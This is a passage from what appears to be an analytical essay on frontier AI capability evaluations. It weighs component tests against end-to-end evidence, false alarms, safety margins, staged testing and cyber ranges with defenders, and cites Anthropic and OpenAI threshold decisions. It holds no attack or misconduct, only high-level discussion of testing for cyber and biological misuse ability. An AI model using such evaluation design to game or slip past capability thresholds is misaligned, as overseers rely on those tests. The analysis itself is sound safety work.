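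Such measures can also miss a large contribution from AI if other factors slow progress by a similar amount. Under Anthropic's July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if progress stays at its usual pace, even if it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic argues that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. In February, before these changes, Anthropic reported that ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

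### Acting on component scores

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to prompt early action, because developers who wait until a model has demonstrably crossed a dangerous level may have no time to build protections. Component tests can provide an early warning because models often gain an individual ability before they can combine it with the others needed to cause harm.

A second argument for automated tests is that they take less time. OpenAI adopted them partly because it was releasing models more often. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. A developer that repeated such a trial for every model would have little time left to recruit participants or analyze the results.

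The third argument is that missing safeguards could cost far more than unnecessary ones. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million, and going without them would lead to $10 billion in expected damage if the model has the dangerous ability. If the safeguards work, they are worth their cost whenever the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 0.1%. A high component score would therefore justify them even if such scores were false alarms 95% of the time.

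OpenAI followed similar reasoning in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra was Critical.

However, caution has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by network defenders. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. The cut suggests that most of the blocked requests were harmless. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong to apply safeguards, because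 a developer can narrow its blocks without changing its judgment about a threshold.

Developers can also reduce the harm from false alarms by giving trusted users wider access. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

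### Requiring end-to-end evidence

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND make part of the opposing case by calling for security tests against active defenders. If an agent can solve puzzles but can't break into a monitored network, a developer that relies on puzzles will raise a false alarm. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping fixed tests, which it said could be overly conservative compared with the actual danger.

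False alarms also make later warnings less credible. When every new model passes the same written tests, the tests no longer help distinguish between models, and the public may stop paying attention. Working exploits in a current browser are harder to dismiss because the browser's maintainers can check them. OpenAI reported the flaws so that the maintainers could fix them.

A developer that controls access to the model may be able to wait for such evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that somebody will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. The developer could then withdraw the model.

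That reply is weaker for models with public weights, which nobody can withdraw, and for stolen models. It also assumes that the first serious misuse is small. OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the first clear end-to-end evidence of these risks could be a disaster. Nobody should run the most realistic test for biological risks.

Some of this disagreement disappears if developers use different standards for different decisions. In the cost example, a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability is ample reason for safeguards, but it would not support a public statement that the model can help novices make weapons. OpenAI's wording in biology reflects this difference. The company treats Astra as High without claiming to have shown that the model meets that threshold.

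### Safety margins

With a safety margin, a developer acts before a model reaches the threshold. The margin can allow for better elicitation, statistical uncertainty and progress before the next assessment, but its size is hard to choose. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a threshold, but Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one field were not designed to verify the buffer. Anthropic replaced the figure with a requirement to make informal estimates because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

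Margins are easier to calculate for tests that more closely resemble whole tasks. If a model's time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, a developer that assesses its models every six months needs a margin of about 1.8 times in task length, and more if progress is faster. If a model fails all ten runs of a task, the margin should allow for a true success rate of up to 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Nobody knows how many points on a written test correspond to a given increase in a novice's success in the laboratory.

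A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. It cannot make up for a test that measures the wrong ability. For example, a phone agent with a low step match rate can complete more tasks than one with a high rate, so a margin on step match rates might have to be so wide that it covers almost every model.

### Staged tests

Staged testing runs cheap component tests first, then expensive end-to-end tests on the models that score highly. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives follow this pattern. The second stage removes some false alarms, but it can also miss dangerous models that the first stage caught. Suppose the first stage detects 90% of dangerous models and the second detects 80% of the dangerous models that reach it. If the developer adds safeguards only to models flagged at both stages, 72% of the dangerous models will get them.

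The developer can instead add safeguards after the first stage, as OpenAI did with Astra, and remove them only if the second stage gives strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If it never removes them, 90% of the dangerous models keep their safeguards, but so does every safe model that the first stage wrongly flagged. Ten failed runs would be weak evidence for removing them, and it would be better to have a few hundred, across varied targets and with good elicitation.

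A model that scores low in the first stage of testing may never reach the second, even if a good harness or a human partner would make it dangerous. Developers could estimate how often this happens by running the full end-to-end tests on a random sample of low-scoring models.

### Defended ranges

A cyber range with defenders can test whether an agent still succeeds when its attacks are detected and countered. Adding defenders addresses one reason that current range results may overstate the danger, but it can also make results understate it. An agent that fails against one strong defender may still succeed against small companies that have no security team.

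The right cyber range depends on the threshold. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones. Both terms describe how well the systems are secured, but not whether a security team is watching them. Two evaluators could therefore run the same agent against the same network, one with defenders and one without, and reach different conclusions about whether it meets the threshold.

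Testing an agent on the same network with and without defenders would separate its ability to break in from the defenders' ability to stop it, and would show which safeguards matter most. If the agent succeeds only without defenders, helping poorly protected organizations could prevent much of the harm. If it also succeeds against good defenders, restrictions on the model itself become more important. In biology, the closest substitute for a test against defenders is a trial in which people use the model to carry out harmless laboratory procedures that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones.
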